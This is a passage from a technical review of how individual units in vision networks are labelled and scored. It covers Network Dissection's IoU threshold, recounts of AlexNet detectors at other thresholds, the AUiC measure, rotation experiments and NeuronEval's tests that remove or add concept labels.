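They also compared scores on the 1,000 output units of a ResNet-50, keeping CLIP and the images the same. SoftWPMI found the correct class for 95.0% of the units, WPMI for 87.0% and cosine for 15.9%. They suggest that cosine gives too much weight to images that barely activate the unit. The comparison somewhat favours WPMI, because they chose its settings, including the 28 images, based on results for the same output units, but that can hardly account for its 71-point lead over cosine.

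### Why the scores disagree about the lamp unit

A second unit, included for comparison with the lamp unit, ranks five of the ten lamp images first and the other five in the middle of the dataset. Pearson correlation, cosine and MAD depend on the exact activations, so for these three scores the table sets each unit's top 100 activations to 1 and the rest to 0.

| Score | NeuronEval's name | Needs an activation cut-off | Lamp unit | Second unit |
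|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, activation predicts concept | inverse AUC | no | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| AUC, concept predicts activation | AUC | yes | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Average precision, activation predicts concept | inverse AUPRC | no | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| Average precision, concept predicts activation | AUPRC | yes | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Pearson correlation | correlation | no | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Spearman correlation | Spearman correlation | no | 0.05 | 0.03 |
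| Cosine similarity | cosine | no | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Mean activation difference | MAD | no | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Weighted pointwise mutual information | WPMI | yes | – | – |
| IoU at the top 1% | IoU | yes | 0.10 | 0.05 |

WPMI cannot be computed here because it needs concept probabilities. Inverse AUC, inverse AUPRC and MAD need yes-or-no concept labels, so a researcher who gets probabilities from a model has to choose a cut-off for the concept rather than for the activation.

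The lamp unit's high AUC and MAD come from the 9,900 images that have no lamp and rank below all the lamps. Adding another 90,000 such images would raise its AUC to 0.999, but average precision would stay at 0.06. IoU would also stay at 0.10 if the same 100 images counted as active. But if the cut-off stayed at the top 1%, 1,000 images would count as active and IoU would fall to 0.01.

The gap between 0.31 and 0.10 arises mostly because correlation and IoU use different scales. For a rare concept and a strict cut-off, the correlation between a unit's yes-or-no activity and the concept is close to √(precision × recall). The lamp unit has a precision of 0.1 and a recall of 1, so its correlation is about 0.32, while its IoU is 0.10. A correlation of 0.3 therefore doesn't indicate a better match than an IoU of 0.1.

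AUC and average precision, by contrast, give opposite rankings of the two units. Someone searching for photographs of lamps would prefer the second unit, whose first five results are all correct, but the first unit is better for narrowing 10,000 images down to 100 without losing a lamp. IoU at the top 1% is also higher for the first unit, but only because of the cut-off. If only the top five images counted as active, the second unit would have an IoU of 0.5 and the first an IoU of zero.

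### How the ranking of labelling methods changes with the score

Two papers from April 2026 evaluate labelling methods with several of these scores. In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) try to avoid labelling units with things that merely appear alongside the real concept. For example, a unit that responds to cartons might get the label "cat" because cats often sit in them.

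Their method, CSP, pairs each of a unit's 30 most activating images with a similar image that activates it below average. It represents every image as a vector from a CLIP model, and subtracts from the vector of each activating image the part it shares with its partner:

adjusted vector = v − γ × (v · w) × w

Here v is the activating image, w is its partner and γ sets the strength of the subtraction. CSP averages the adjusted vectors, giving more weight to stronger activations, and picks the label whose text vector best fits the average. For one unit, other methods chose "spider" or "garden spider", while CSP chose "spider web", which activated the unit much more strongly. Subtracting too much can also produce a wrong label. With γ = 1, CSP labelled an elephant unit "elephant tree", a plant, because the partner images showed other animals, but with γ = 0.5 it chose "African elephant".

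Bouanani and colleagues compared CSP at γ = 1 with three other methods on 200 units from each of four models. Mean activation here is the unit's average activation on images generated from its label, as a share of its highest activation on real images. These are averages over the four models, with the same list of candidate labels for every method:

| Method | Mean activation | AUC | Pearson correlation |
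|---|---|---|---|
| CSP | 41% | 0.87 | 0.24 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 38% | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| Linear explanations | 37% | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| SemanticLens | 36% | 0.81 | 0.23 |

CSP extends SemanticLens by adding the subtraction. Linear explanations rank third by mean activation, tie for first by AUC and lead clearly by correlation, as they do on each of the four models. Bouanani and colleagues point out that correlation suits linear explanations because they fit the full range of activation. CSP works from the top 30 images and does best on mean activation, which measures how strongly a label activates the unit.

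Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, found another change of order. In their method, a language model proposes a label, an image generator draws it, and the unit's mean activation on the drawings guides the next proposal. They preferred mean activation to AUC as a guide partly because AUC often reaches its maximum, after which it cannot show which of two labels is better. For 100 units of a ResNet-50 trained on scenes, they report:

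| Method | AUC | MAD | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.94 | 4.27 | 0.036 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.89 | 3.69 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.84 | 2.04 | 0.016 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.84 | 2.74 | 0.057 |

Describe-and-Dissect, which summarises captions of a unit's most activating image regions, ties for last by AUC but comes first by correlation. It also has the highest correlation on a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. LINE has the highest correlation on the other four models in the study, and the highest AUC and MAD on all six. The AUC and MAD results come from generated images, while the correlations come from comparing activations with SigLIP's ratings, so the type of image may partly explain why the rankings differ.

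A method does not always get the best result on the score it optimises. INVERT chooses labels by their AUC on real photographs, yet CLIP-Dissect has a higher AUC on generated images for both networks trained on scenes. Linear explanations also no longer had the highest correlation when Bouanani and colleagues labelled 64 sparse-autoencoder features of a skin-lesion model. With only the eight diagnoses as candidate labels, CLIP-Dissect had a correlation of 0.21, linear explanations 0.14 and CSP 0.12. They attribute linear explanations' result to the regression settings and the small number of images that activated each feature. They attribute CSP's poor result to partner images that were almost identical to the activating ones, so the subtraction removed most of the useful information.

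## Setting the acceptance threshold and counting units

Every unit has a best-scoring concept, even if the unit matches no concept well, so the researcher has to set a minimum score before counting detectors. Network Dissection requires an IoU above 0.04, and later studies often keep this threshold.

### The case for and against 0.04

In 2017, Bau and colleagues defended the acceptance threshold in a single sentence, writing that other thresholds change how many units count as detectors in every network but that "relative orderings remain stable". If ResNet has more detectors than VGG at 0.04, it should also have more at 0.03 or 0.06. They show no counts at other thresholds. Zhou and colleagues repeat the sentence in the journal version. They discuss the activation cut-off there at some length and illustrate its effects, but do neither for the acceptance threshold.

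The same group also used 0.05 to select labels for the human check in *GAN Dissection* (2018), then went back to 0.04 in 2020. Even if the order of networks is stable, that only justifies using 0.04 to compare networks, and doesn't show that a unit with an IoU of 0.05 is a detector.

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, the philosopher Timo Freiesleben (2023) calls the IoU threshold of 0.04 surprisingly low and complains that Bau and colleagues never explain it. He adds that even their best examples reach an IoU of only about 0.30. In ResNet, the network with the most detectors, only a small fraction of the units pass, and only about a quarter of Broden's concepts match any unit, though up to 37 units match "airplane". He concludes that there is very little evidence that single units represent human concepts.

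He is right that the 0.04 threshold is unexplained. Whether it is low depends on the concept, since it is very strict for buildings and very lenient for objects about as large as the unit's active area. Using it for every concept is a bigger problem than the value itself.

Freiesleben also asks for evidence that a network uses these units. He expects that removing all 37 airplane units would only slightly reduce ResNet's ability to recognise airplanes, but he did not test this. The ski-resort experiment from the first section gives some reason to doubt his prediction, since removing 20 units left the network barely better than guessing at recognising ski resorts. However, Bau and colleagues had picked those units for their effect on ski-resort recognition, not for their labels. A stricter IoU threshold would not show whether the network uses a unit, because IoU measures only where the unit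 is active.

### What the human ratings say about the threshold

The human ratings from 2017 are the best available check on the labels, although Bau and colleagues did not design them to test the threshold. They cover all five convolutional layers of AlexNet, conv1 to conv5:

| Layer | Units people could interpret | Human labels accepted | Automatic labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
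| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The raters did not know which labels came from people and which from Network Dissection. In the journal version, Zhou and colleagues break the results down by type of concept. In conv5, raters accepted 86% of the automatic labels for scenes and 75% for objects, but only 39% for textures. They accepted 96% of the human labels for textures, so they could recognise textures well enough. The texture figures come from only 23 units, but they suggest a threshold suitable for objects may be too low for textures.

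Neither paper breaks the ratings down by IoU. Such a breakdown would be the most direct way to choose a threshold, because it would show whether people accept more labels at 0.10 than at 0.04 and where acceptance starts to fall.

As a rough comparison, if raters accepted 71% of the labels for 194 units, they accepted about 138. MIT CSAIL's public results for conv5 of an AlexNet trained on Places list only 102 units above 0.04. If the raters saw units from the same network, at least 36 units below the threshold had labels that raters found descriptive. The threshold would then reject many good labels and accept some bad ones.

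### Recounting conv5 at other thresholds

The list from MIT CSAIL gives a label and an IoU for each of the 256 units in conv5, so anyone can repeat the count at a different threshold. The 102 units above 0.04 cover 64 concepts, counting "skyscraper" twice, as an object and as a scene. The MIT CSAIL page cited in the first section lists 99 units and 61 concepts for the same layer after longer training.

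The list rounds each IoU to two decimals, so a unit shown at 0.05 could be anywhere between 0.045 and 0.055. Recounts at 0.03, 0.05 and 0.10 are therefore ranges. The table also includes MIT CSAIL's list for conv4 at iteration 1,108, when training had barely begun:

| IoU above | Trained conv5: units | Trained conv5: concepts | Early conv4: units | Early conv4: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 118–175 | 70–97 | 195–265 | 25–35 |
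| 0.04 | 102 | 64 | 166 | 20 |
| 0.05 | 65–90 | 45–57 | 115–147 | 12–17 |
| 0.10 | 14–16 | 13–14 | 30–40 | 4 |

A small change in the threshold greatly changes the number of detectors in conv5. Raising it from 0.04 to 0.05 removes between 12 and 37 of the 102 detectors, and lowering it to 0.03 adds between 16 and 73. The list shows 28 units with a score of 0.04, of which 12 passed and 16 failed, so slightly different images or masks could have changed the result for any of them. A statement such as "40% of the units are detectors" therefore means little without the threshold.

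### Why counts of units and concepts disagree

Counting only the units that pass can favour a layer that has hardly been trained. At a threshold of 0.04, 43% of the units pass in the early conv4, compared with 40% in the trained conv5. But the 166 passing units in the early conv4 cover only 20 concepts, because 42 are labelled "grass", 37 "banded" and 20 "sky".

This repetition remains at a higher threshold. At 0.10, the early layer still has at least 30 units that pass, about twice as many as the trained one, but they cover only grass, sky, banded and chequered. Many of them probably respond to the same simple patterns. Bau and colleagues found that object detectors in conv5 began to appear only after about 10,000 training iterations, so these "grass" units may well be responding to a green texture.

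The number of unique detectors also shows the effect of training more clearly than the number of matched units does. At an early checkpoint of conv5, MIT CSAIL lists 88 matched units covering 29 concepts. Later in training, the layer had only 16% more matched units (102), but the number of concepts had more than doubled to 64.

The number of matched units and the number of concepts can rank networks in opposite orders. Two other networks on the site each have 256 units in conv5. One has 60 matched units covering 16 concepts, and the other has 48 covering 21.

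Counting unique detectors has its own weakness, because a single unit is enough to add a concept. In the trained conv5, 42 of the 64 concepts depend on one unit each. If that unit's label is wrong, the concept disappears from the count. Grass has six units, so it would stay in the count if one of them were mislabelled.

The lists also allow a small test of the claim that thresholds do not affect the order. In conv3, MIT CSAIL lists 101 of 384 units above 0.04, covering 38 concepts. Rounding does not matter at 0.035 and 0.045, because these values lie exactly between two displayed scores:

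| IoU above | conv3: units | conv5: units | conv3: concepts | conv5: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.035 | 124 | 118 | 42 | 70 |
| 0.04 | 101 | 102 | 38 | 64 |
| 0.045 | 84 | 90 | 33 | 57 |

The order of the two layers by matched units reverses at around 0.04, while their order by unique detectors stays the same. This supports the claim for unique detectors, the count Bau and colleagues use to compare networks. The test is limited because it compares two layers rather than two architectures, and because the gap in unique detectors is very large.

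### The Area Under inspectability Curve

Losch, Fritz and Schiele (2021), in *Semantic Bottlenecks*, avoid choosing a threshold by combining the results for all thresholds into one measure, the Area Under inspectability Curve (AUiC). They object to three of Network Dissection's settings.

They first object to the threshold. A layer gets a perfect result if every unit passes, even though each unit's IoU could be barely above 0.04. They call this a "false sense of security".

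They also object to setting the cut-off at a fixed top fraction of activations, because some of their own units can only output 0 or 1. If such a unit outputs 1 on more than 0.5% of positions, its cut-off becomes 1. No activation exceeds that, so a procedure that counts only values above the cut-off treats the unit as never active.

Finally, they object to IoU's bias against small concepts.

The first step in calculating AUiC is to score each pair of unit and concept by the average of two IoUs. One is the ordinary IoU, and the other is the IoU between the area where the unit is inactive and the area without the concept. The paper calls this average "mIoU", but "balanced IoU" is clearer here because the average is not taken over units. Each pair uses the activation cut-off that gives the highest balanced IoU, and each unit then gets the concept with the highest score.

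The next step is to count the units that pass each threshold from 0.5 to 1 and take the area under the resulting curve. For a layer with K units:

AUiC = (2 / K) × ∫ from 0.5 to 1 of (number of units with balanced IoU ≥ ξ) dξ

Here ξ is the threshold, and the factor of 2 makes the result range from 0 to 1. The integral can be worked out one unit at a time. A unit with a balanced IoU of 0.65 counts at every threshold from 0.5 to 0.65, so it adds 0.15 to the area, or 0.30 after doubling. AUiC is therefore the average over all units of

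2 × balanced IoU − 1

with negative values counted as zero.

Suppose a unit is active on 300 of 10,000 pixels, and 150 of these lie on a concept that also covers 300 pixels. The ordinary IoU is 150 / 450 = 0.33. The unit is inactive on 9,550 pixels outside the concept, so the second IoU is 9,550 / 9,850 = 0.97. The balanced IoU is 0.65, and the unit contributes 0.30 to the average, slightly less than its ordinary IoU. For small concepts, AUiC is therefore close to the average IoU of the units. A balanced IoU of 0.55 is then a much weaker match than an ordinary IoU of 0.55.

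Losch and colleagues developed the measure to test semantic bottlenecks, which are narrow layers that they insert into a trained network. Their networks segment photographs of streets from a dataset called Cityscapes. In a supervised bottleneck, they train each unit to match a named concept. An unsupervised bottleneck uses no concept labels but is trained so that only one of its units is active at each position. They report these scores for ordinary layers and bottlenecks:

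| Concepts | Position in the network | Ordinary layer | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 Cityscapes classes | middle | 0.05 | almost 0.6 (unsupervised) |
| 19 Cityscapes classes | late | 0.1 | 0.6 (unsupervised) |
| Broden, without scenes | late | below 0.05 | up to 0.2 (supervised) |

Losch, Fritz and Schiele also tested object parts such as wheels and headlights in a short earlier version, *Semantic Bottleneck Layers*. A supervised bottleneck raised AUiC from below 0.1 to above 0.3, though they had annotated only 11 images for this test.

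The 2021 paper also applies both methods to the same layer, an unsupervised bottleneck with 25 units. Network Dissection with its default settings assigned a concept to 4 of the units, and the new method to 20. Losch and colleagues changed the cut-off, the score and the threshold together, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the difference. Network Dissection's fixed cut-off probably accounts for a lot of it, because these units output only 0 or 1.

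The same problem affects their evidence that IoU is biased. One unit, trained to match "hair", was labelled "torso" under IoU, with a score of 0.07. Under balanced IoU, its best labels were "person" at 0.57 and "hair" at 0.55. But a balanced IoU of 0.55 is possible only if the ordinary IoU with "hair" is at least about 0.10, which is higher than the 0.07 for "torso". The two results must therefore come from different cut-offs or other settings, so the new score may explain only part of the improvement.

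AUiC removes the acceptance threshold, but its formulas use the same images to fit the cut-offs and to calculate the scores, which makes the scores somewhat too high. It also ignores repetition. Averaging the IoUs in MIT CSAIL's lists, which is roughly what AUiC does for small concepts, gives 0.046 for the early conv4 and 0.042 for the trained conv5, so the early layer again scores higher despite having less than a third as many concepts.

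### Does the rotation result hold?

The most important result that depends on these counts comes from Bau and colleagues, who rotated a layer of AlexNet, replacing its units with random mixtures of the original ones. The number of unique detectors fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller falls. If concepts matched most directions equally well, the count should have stayed about the same.

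Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the count fell in both. When they retrained the later layers, the scene network reached 51.7% accuracy with the rotated layer, nearly the same as the 51.9% with the original.

Neither paper gives the fall at other thresholds, so the exact figure of 80% may apply only to 0.04. The direction of the result is more secure, because it is also supported by a comparison that needs no acceptance threshold. Zhou and colleagues compared the best single unit with the best random combination for five concepts, and the single unit had the higher IoU for most of them.

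The result does not extend to every network, however. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, repeated the experiment on three image classifiers, still using the top 0.5% of activations and a threshold of 0.04:

| Network | ReLU at the end of the layer | Share of matched units after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | yes | falls |
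| ResNet-50, modified | no | stays about the same |
| ConvNeXt | no | rises |

They attribute the difference to the ReLU, which acts on each unit separately and sets negative values to zero. Swapping two units or multiplying one by a positive number has the same effect before the ReLU as after it. Rotation is different because, when applied before the ReLU, it mixes in negative values that the ReLU would otherwise have removed. The ReLU therefore distinguishes single units from other directions, and nothing comparable does so in a layer without one.

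The modified ResNet-50 is the most useful comparison because it differs from the original mainly in the missing ReLU. It still classified 76.1% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Both networks without the final ReLU had far fewer matched units at the start, so their counts could not fall as far, but this cannot explain why ConvNeXt's count rose.

The rotation result therefore holds for AlexNet and at least one newer network with a ReLU, but it is not a general reason to prefer single units over other directions.

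### Comparing architectures

Bau and colleagues ranked the architectures by the number of unique detectors in their last convolutional layer. ResNet came first, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues added DenseNet, which came second. But when they divided the number of unique detectors by the number of units in the layer, VGG came first. They prefer the undivided count because it measures how many concepts a layer covers, but they warn that it might favour large networks.

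They had good evidence for this warning. When they tripled the width of AlexNet's conv5 from 256 to 768 units, the number of unique detectors rose clearly, while accuracy changed by only about half a percentage point. Widening the layer further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few new concepts. Correcting for width by dividing by the number of units is also unfair, since it penalises a wide layer once extra units stop matching new concepts.

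A better comparison would draw the same number of units at random from each layer and count the concepts they cover, averaged over many draws. For example, the 384 units in conv3 of AlexNet cover 38 concepts. A random 256 of them, the number of units in conv5, would cover about 31 concepts on average, compared with 64 for conv5. Without this correction, the ranking of architectures partly reflects the width of their layers.

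Comparisons within one architecture are safer, because the layers have the same width. Bau and colleagues found more unique detectors in networks trained on scenes than in those trained on ImageNet's objects. They also trained AlexNet several times from different random starting points and got similar counts, so chance differences between training runs probably do not explain such results. The choice of concepts could still matter, since 468 of Broden's 1,197 concepts are scenes.

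### Setting a threshold for each concept

A researcher can replace the fixed 0.04 with a threshold based on a null score, the score a concept gets when there is no real match. One way to get null scores is to shuffle the masks, pairing each activation map with the concept masks of a different image, and calculate the IoU as usual. For each concept, the shuffling should include only images with labels in that concept's category, because the ordinary score uses only those images.

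Moving whole masks between images is better than scattering their pixels because the null score then includes accidental overlap caused by position. For example, skies are usually at the top of a photograph, so a unit that is active near the top of every image will overlap with sky masks even after shuffling.

Each concept's threshold should be high enough that shuffled scores rarely exceed it. The more concepts there are, the rarer this must be, a problem that INVERT's significance test also has. With 1,197 concepts, keeping the share of units with a false match below 5% means that only about one shuffled score in 24,000 may exceed each threshold. A layer of 256 units gives 25,600 scores per concept after 100 shuffles, which is just enough for a rough estimate of the threshold. The researcher then labels each unit with the best of the concepts whose thresholds it passes.

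A label can pass this test fairly easily when the activation cut-off is strict, and a label that passes may still describe the unit poorly. The researcher therefore also needs to set a minimum precision or recall, based on how the labels will be used.

A harder test uses random directions in the same layer. The researcher rotates the layer, scores the new directions against every concept, and requires a real unit to do better. MIT CSAIL lists results for a rotated conv4, in which 49 of 384 random directions pass 0.04 and cover 17 concepts. At least 11 of the 49 match "grid", a texture. Here are the highest scores for some of these concepts, next to those of the single units in the trained conv5:

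| Concept | Best random direction in conv4 | Best unit in conv5 |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Tree | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Skyscraper | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Grass | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Road | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Car | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Wheel | 0.04 | 0.13 |

A real test would rotate conv5 itself, but with these numbers an IoU of 0.09 would be a clear success for "car" and a failure for "grid", so each concept needs its own threshold. A unit that fails could still respond to grids. If many units in a layer respond to grids, a random mixture of them will too, and the test shows only that the single unit is no better than the mixture. In a layer without a ReLU, where Godfrey and colleagues found no advantage for single units, most units might fail.

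Finally, instead of reporting one count, the researcher plots the numbers of matched units and unique detectors against the threshold, along with the same curves for the shuffled masks or random directions. If one network's curve lies above another's throughout, the comparison does not depend on the threshold. If the curves cross, as those for matched units in conv3 and conv5 do near 0.04, the researcher should not claim that either has more detectors.

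If each concept has its own threshold, the horizontal axis can show multiples of that threshold. If the thresholds come from the random directions in the table, the best car unit would score 3.8 times its threshold, the best grass unit 2.6 times, the best tree unit exactly 1 and the best grid unit only about half. Counting only units that score at least twice their threshold would still include units for cars, wheels, grass, roads and skyscrapers, but not for trees or grids.

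## Testing a score by removing and adding labels

Shuffled masks and random directions show whether a unit's score is higher than it would be without a real match, but not whether the score is a sound way to compare labels. A score that gives broad labels higher values will do so for real units and random directions alike. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore test the scores themselves. They start from a label that they take to be correct, deliberately make it worse, and check whether the score goes down.

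### The NeuronEval framework

The NeuronEval framework puts all scores in the same form so that they can be compared. It describes an evaluation by two vectors, each with one entry per input. The activation vector holds the unit's activations. The concept vector holds the probability that each input shows the concept, such as the share of human raters who saw it there. A score is any formula that turns the two vectors into one number. For the "pets" unit from the first section, the activation vector after the cut-off is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0), and the concept vector for "animal" is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1).

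Evaluations in this form differ in the score, the source of the concept vector, the probe dataset, and whether an entry stands for an image, a pixel or a piece of text. Oikarinen and colleagues fit 19 earlier evaluations into it and compare 18 scores. Researchers who show people a unit's most active images and ask whether the label fits are simply measuring precision.

The framework of Oikarinen and colleagues does not cover methods that compare a label's wording with a description people wrote, or methods that explain a unit by its effect on the network's output instead of by the images that activate it. They think the second omission may be the framework's most significant gap. A score can therefore pass their tests and still not help predict what happens when someone switches the unit off.

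### How the two tests work

Both tests use yes-or-no labels. In the missing-labels test, each image with the label loses it with probability one half, so about half of the labels remain. In the extra-labels test, all of these images keep the label, and each image without it gains it with probability

p / (1 − p)

where p is the concept frequency. If 100 out of 10,000 images show a lamp, each of the other 9,900 has a chance of 100 in 9,900 of becoming a "lamp" image, which doubles the number of labels on average. A concept found in more than half of the images cannot take this test, because too few images are left to label.

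Oikarinen and colleagues rescale every score to run from 0 to 1 and count the units whose score falls by more than 0.001. To pass, a score must fall by this much for more than 90% of units in both tests, among real units and also among simulated units that match their concept perfectly.

Removing labels imitates a label that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a unit that is active on all cats, while adding labels imitates one that is too broad, such as "animals" for a unit that is active only on dogs. Oikarinen and colleagues argue that most real mistakes are closely related to one of these two. For example, a label is too narrow if it names only one of several unrelated things a unit responds to, and the label "bird" is too broad for a unit that responds only to flying birds.

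Some wrong labels are neither too broad nor too narrow, such as "African chameleon" for the unit that INVERT later labelled "Chinese text". Neither test imitates this kind of error directly.

### Score changes for a perfect unit

Suppose 100 of 10,000 images show lamps, and a unit is active on exactly those 100. The missing-labels test leaves 50 labels. The unit is active on all 50 labeled images, so recall is still 1, but half of the active images now have no label, so precision falls to 0.5. IoU is 50 / 100 = 0.5. The extra-labels test increases the number of labels to 200. Every active image still has a label, so precision stays at 1, but the unit is active on only half of the labeled images, so recall falls to 0.5. IoU is 100 / 200 = 0.5.

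These numbers would be the same if lamps were ten times rarer. Accuracy is different. Removing 50 labels makes unit and concept disagree on 50 images out of 10,000, so accuracy falls by only 0.005, and adding 100 labels lowers it by 0.01. For any concept frequency p, the falls are:

| Score | Labels removed | Labels added |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.5 | 0 |
| Recall | 0 | 0.5 |
| IoU | 0.5 | 0.5 |
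| F1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Accuracy | p / 2 | p |
| AUC, activation predicts concept | p / (4 − 2p) | 0.25 |
| Average precision, activation predicts concept | 0.5 | 0.5 − p |
| Average precision, concept predicts activation | 0.5 − p / 2 | 0.5 |
| Pearson correlation | at least 0.29 | at least 0.29 |

Oikarinen and colleagues derive the first five rows. The others follow from the definitions of the scores and agree with their simulations after accounting for the rescaling, which halves the values for Pearson correlation.

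AUC drops only from 1 to 0.9975 when the test removes labels, because the 50 unlabelled lamps count as negatives alongside the 9,900 images without a lamp, like the trucks that INVERT's narrow labels left out. For a concept found in fewer than about 0.4% of images, the drop is smaller than the 0.001 that the test requires, and each ImageNet class makes up only 0.1% of images.

### Results for real units

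The experiments cover eight groups of units. Four contain output and hidden units of image classifiers trained on ImageNet and Places365, two contain detectors of bird features, and two contain output units of GPT-2 language models. The table below gives averages over the eight groups. It leaves out two versions of the correlations that use a biased sample of inputs, both of which fail.

| Score | NeuronEval's name | Score falls when labels are removed | Score falls when labels are added | Result |
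|---|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | IoU | 94% | 99.8% | passes |
| F1 | F1-score | 94% | 99.8% | passes |
| Pearson correlation | correlation | 99% | 99.9% | passes |
| Cosine similarity | cosine | 99% | 99% | passes |
| Average precision, concept predicts activation | AUPRC | 96% | 99% | passes |
| Average precision, activation predicts concept | inverse AUPRC | 99% | 96% | borderline |
| Weighted pointwise mutual information | WPMI | 96% | 59% | borderline |
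| Precision | recall | 99% | 0% | fails |
| Balanced accuracy, concept predicts activation | balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | fails |
| AUC, concept predicts activation | AUC | 95% | 59% | fails |
| Recall | precision | 46% | 99.8% | fails |
| AUC, activation predicts concept | inverse AUC | 53% | 99.99% | fails |
| Mean activation difference | MAD | 60% | 99% | fails |
| Balanced accuracy, activation predicts concept | inverse balanced accuracy | 64% | 99.5% | fails |
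| Accuracy | accuracy | 24% | 70% | fails |
| Spearman correlation | Spearman correlation | 64% | 49% | fails |

Precision scores exactly 0% because extra labels can only turn false alarms into hits, so precision never falls. Recall's 46% when labels are removed comes from chance. Random removal leaves recall unchanged on average, but in most of the experiments Oikarinen and colleagues drew only one random set of labels per unit, so recall rose for some units and fell for others. When they averaged over 100 draws for the output units of an ImageNet classifier, the figure for recall fell from 47% to 39%.

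The same reading applies to the 53% for AUC. Suppose a class has 50 photographs among 50,000, and the share of other images that each of the 50 outranks has a standard deviation of 0.05. Removing a random half of the labels then typically moves AUC by about 0.007 in either direction, nearly 30 times the systematic fall of 0.00025, so the probability that AUC falls for such a unit is close to one half.

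WPMI is borderline because its result depends on λ, the penalty for common concepts. Without this penalty, adding labels can never lower the WPMI score. In the extra-labels test, WPMI falls for every hidden unit of the two classifiers but for none of the language models' output units.

Average precision in the first direction passes with real units. With perfect units it fails, but only at 49.9%, the highest concept frequency that Oikarinen and colleagues simulated. At that frequency, doubling the labels puts one on almost every image. The chance level of average precision equals the concept frequency, so the score can hardly fall. Few visual concepts are that common, so this failure matters little in practice.

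Two details weaken the result for IoU. The correct concept for a hidden unit is unknown, so Oikarinen and colleagues used the one with the highest IoU at the top 0.5% of activations. This choice favors IoU, which passed for at least 99.8% of these units. For the scene classifier's output units, whose correct concepts are known, IoU fell for only 57% of units when labels were removed. It would have failed the test if that group had been judged on its own.

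### Why rare concepts cause most of the failures

Oikarinen and colleagues trace most of the failures to class imbalance, where far more images lack the concept than contain it. They simulated perfect units at five concept frequencies between 49.9% and 0.01%. AUC (in both directions), accuracy and MAD fail only at frequencies below 1%. Precision and recall fail at every frequency.

The real units follow the same pattern. Each bird feature appears in at least 5% of the photographs. In both groups of bird-feature detectors, AUC with activation as the predictor fell for 100% of units in both tests. For the ImageNet output units, it fell for only 21% when labels were removed. The average of 53% therefore depends partly on how many groups with rare concepts the study included.

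Oikarinen and colleagues add that this agrees with the conventional statistical advice to use average precision instead of AUC on imbalanced data. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute that advice in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. They show that average precision is not generally better than AUC on imbalanced data and can unduly favour improvements for groups in which positive cases are more common.

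In the label tests, AUC with activation as the predictor can hardly distinguish a correct label for a rare concept from one that is too narrow. It falls by 0.25 when a label becomes too broad, however rare the concept is. These findings are more specific than the general advice and don't depend on it being right.

Insensitivity to missing labels can be useful. If annotators missed half of the lamps at random, a researcher would want a score that stays the same. *Positive-unlabelled* data contain some confirmed examples and many unchecked images. For such data, *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2017) points out that recall can be estimated directly from the confirmed examples, while precision also requires an estimate of how common the concept is.

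Spearman correlation is a special case because its failure seems to depend on how ties are ranked. When tied images share their average rank, as is usual, Spearman and Pearson correlation are identical for yes-or-no data, so a perfect unit would pass. Yet in the simulations Spearman falls much less than Pearson. For example, removing labels at a concept frequency of 0.1% lowers Spearman by 0.0006 and Pearson by 0.147. Oikarinen and colleagues define ranks as running from 1 to the number of images, which suggests that tied images received different ranks in an arbitrary order.

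Shared ranks would also help with a unit whose activations are all different. By the formula in the section on AUC and correlation, such a unit has a Spearman correlation of 0.055 if it ranks every image of a concept present in 0.1% of images first. Either test would lower this to about 0.039, which is a fall of 0.008 after rescaling and well above the margin. The fall still shrinks towards zero as concepts get rarer, so Spearman remains a poor choice for very rare concepts, but the table may exaggerate its failure.

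### Other proportions and real categories

Halving and doubling are arbitrary choices. For the ImageNet output units, Oikarinen and colleagues also kept a third or three quarters of the labels, and multiplied their number by 1.33 or 3:

| Score | Labels kept: 33% | 50% | 75% | Labels multiplied by 1.33 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 97% | 95% | 92% | 99% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Pearson correlation | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
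| Precision | 99.6% | 96% | 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AUC, activation predicts concept | 25% | 21% | 16% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Accuracy | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16% | 63% | 99.9% |

The five passing scores pass with all of these proportions. Accuracy is the most sensitive to them. It passes the extra-labels test if the number of labels triples, but it still fails the other test completely.

More importantly, random labels may not resemble real mistakes, since a label that is too broad adds related images, not random ones. To check this, Oikarinen and colleagues used WordNet, a database that arranges words into categories and subcategories. They replaced each class with the smallest category containing it, and each category with its largest subcategory.

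Every score kept its pass or fail verdict, but some of the percentages changed a lot. With real categories, the share of units whose IoU fell when the label became too narrow dropped from 97% to 92%. When the label became too broad, the share of units whose score fell rose from 17% to 52% for AUC with the concept as predictor, and from 46% to 71% for accuracy. Oikarinen and colleagues call the results essentially identical, which is fair for the verdicts but not for the percentages.

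These units were a classifier's outputs, which are trained to separate each class from related classes, whereas hidden units are not directly trained to do this. If a hidden "beagle" unit is also active on many other dogs, changing its label to "dog" may raise the IoU, and it would then be hard to say that "beagle" was the correct label.

### When extra labels raise the IoU of an imperfect unit

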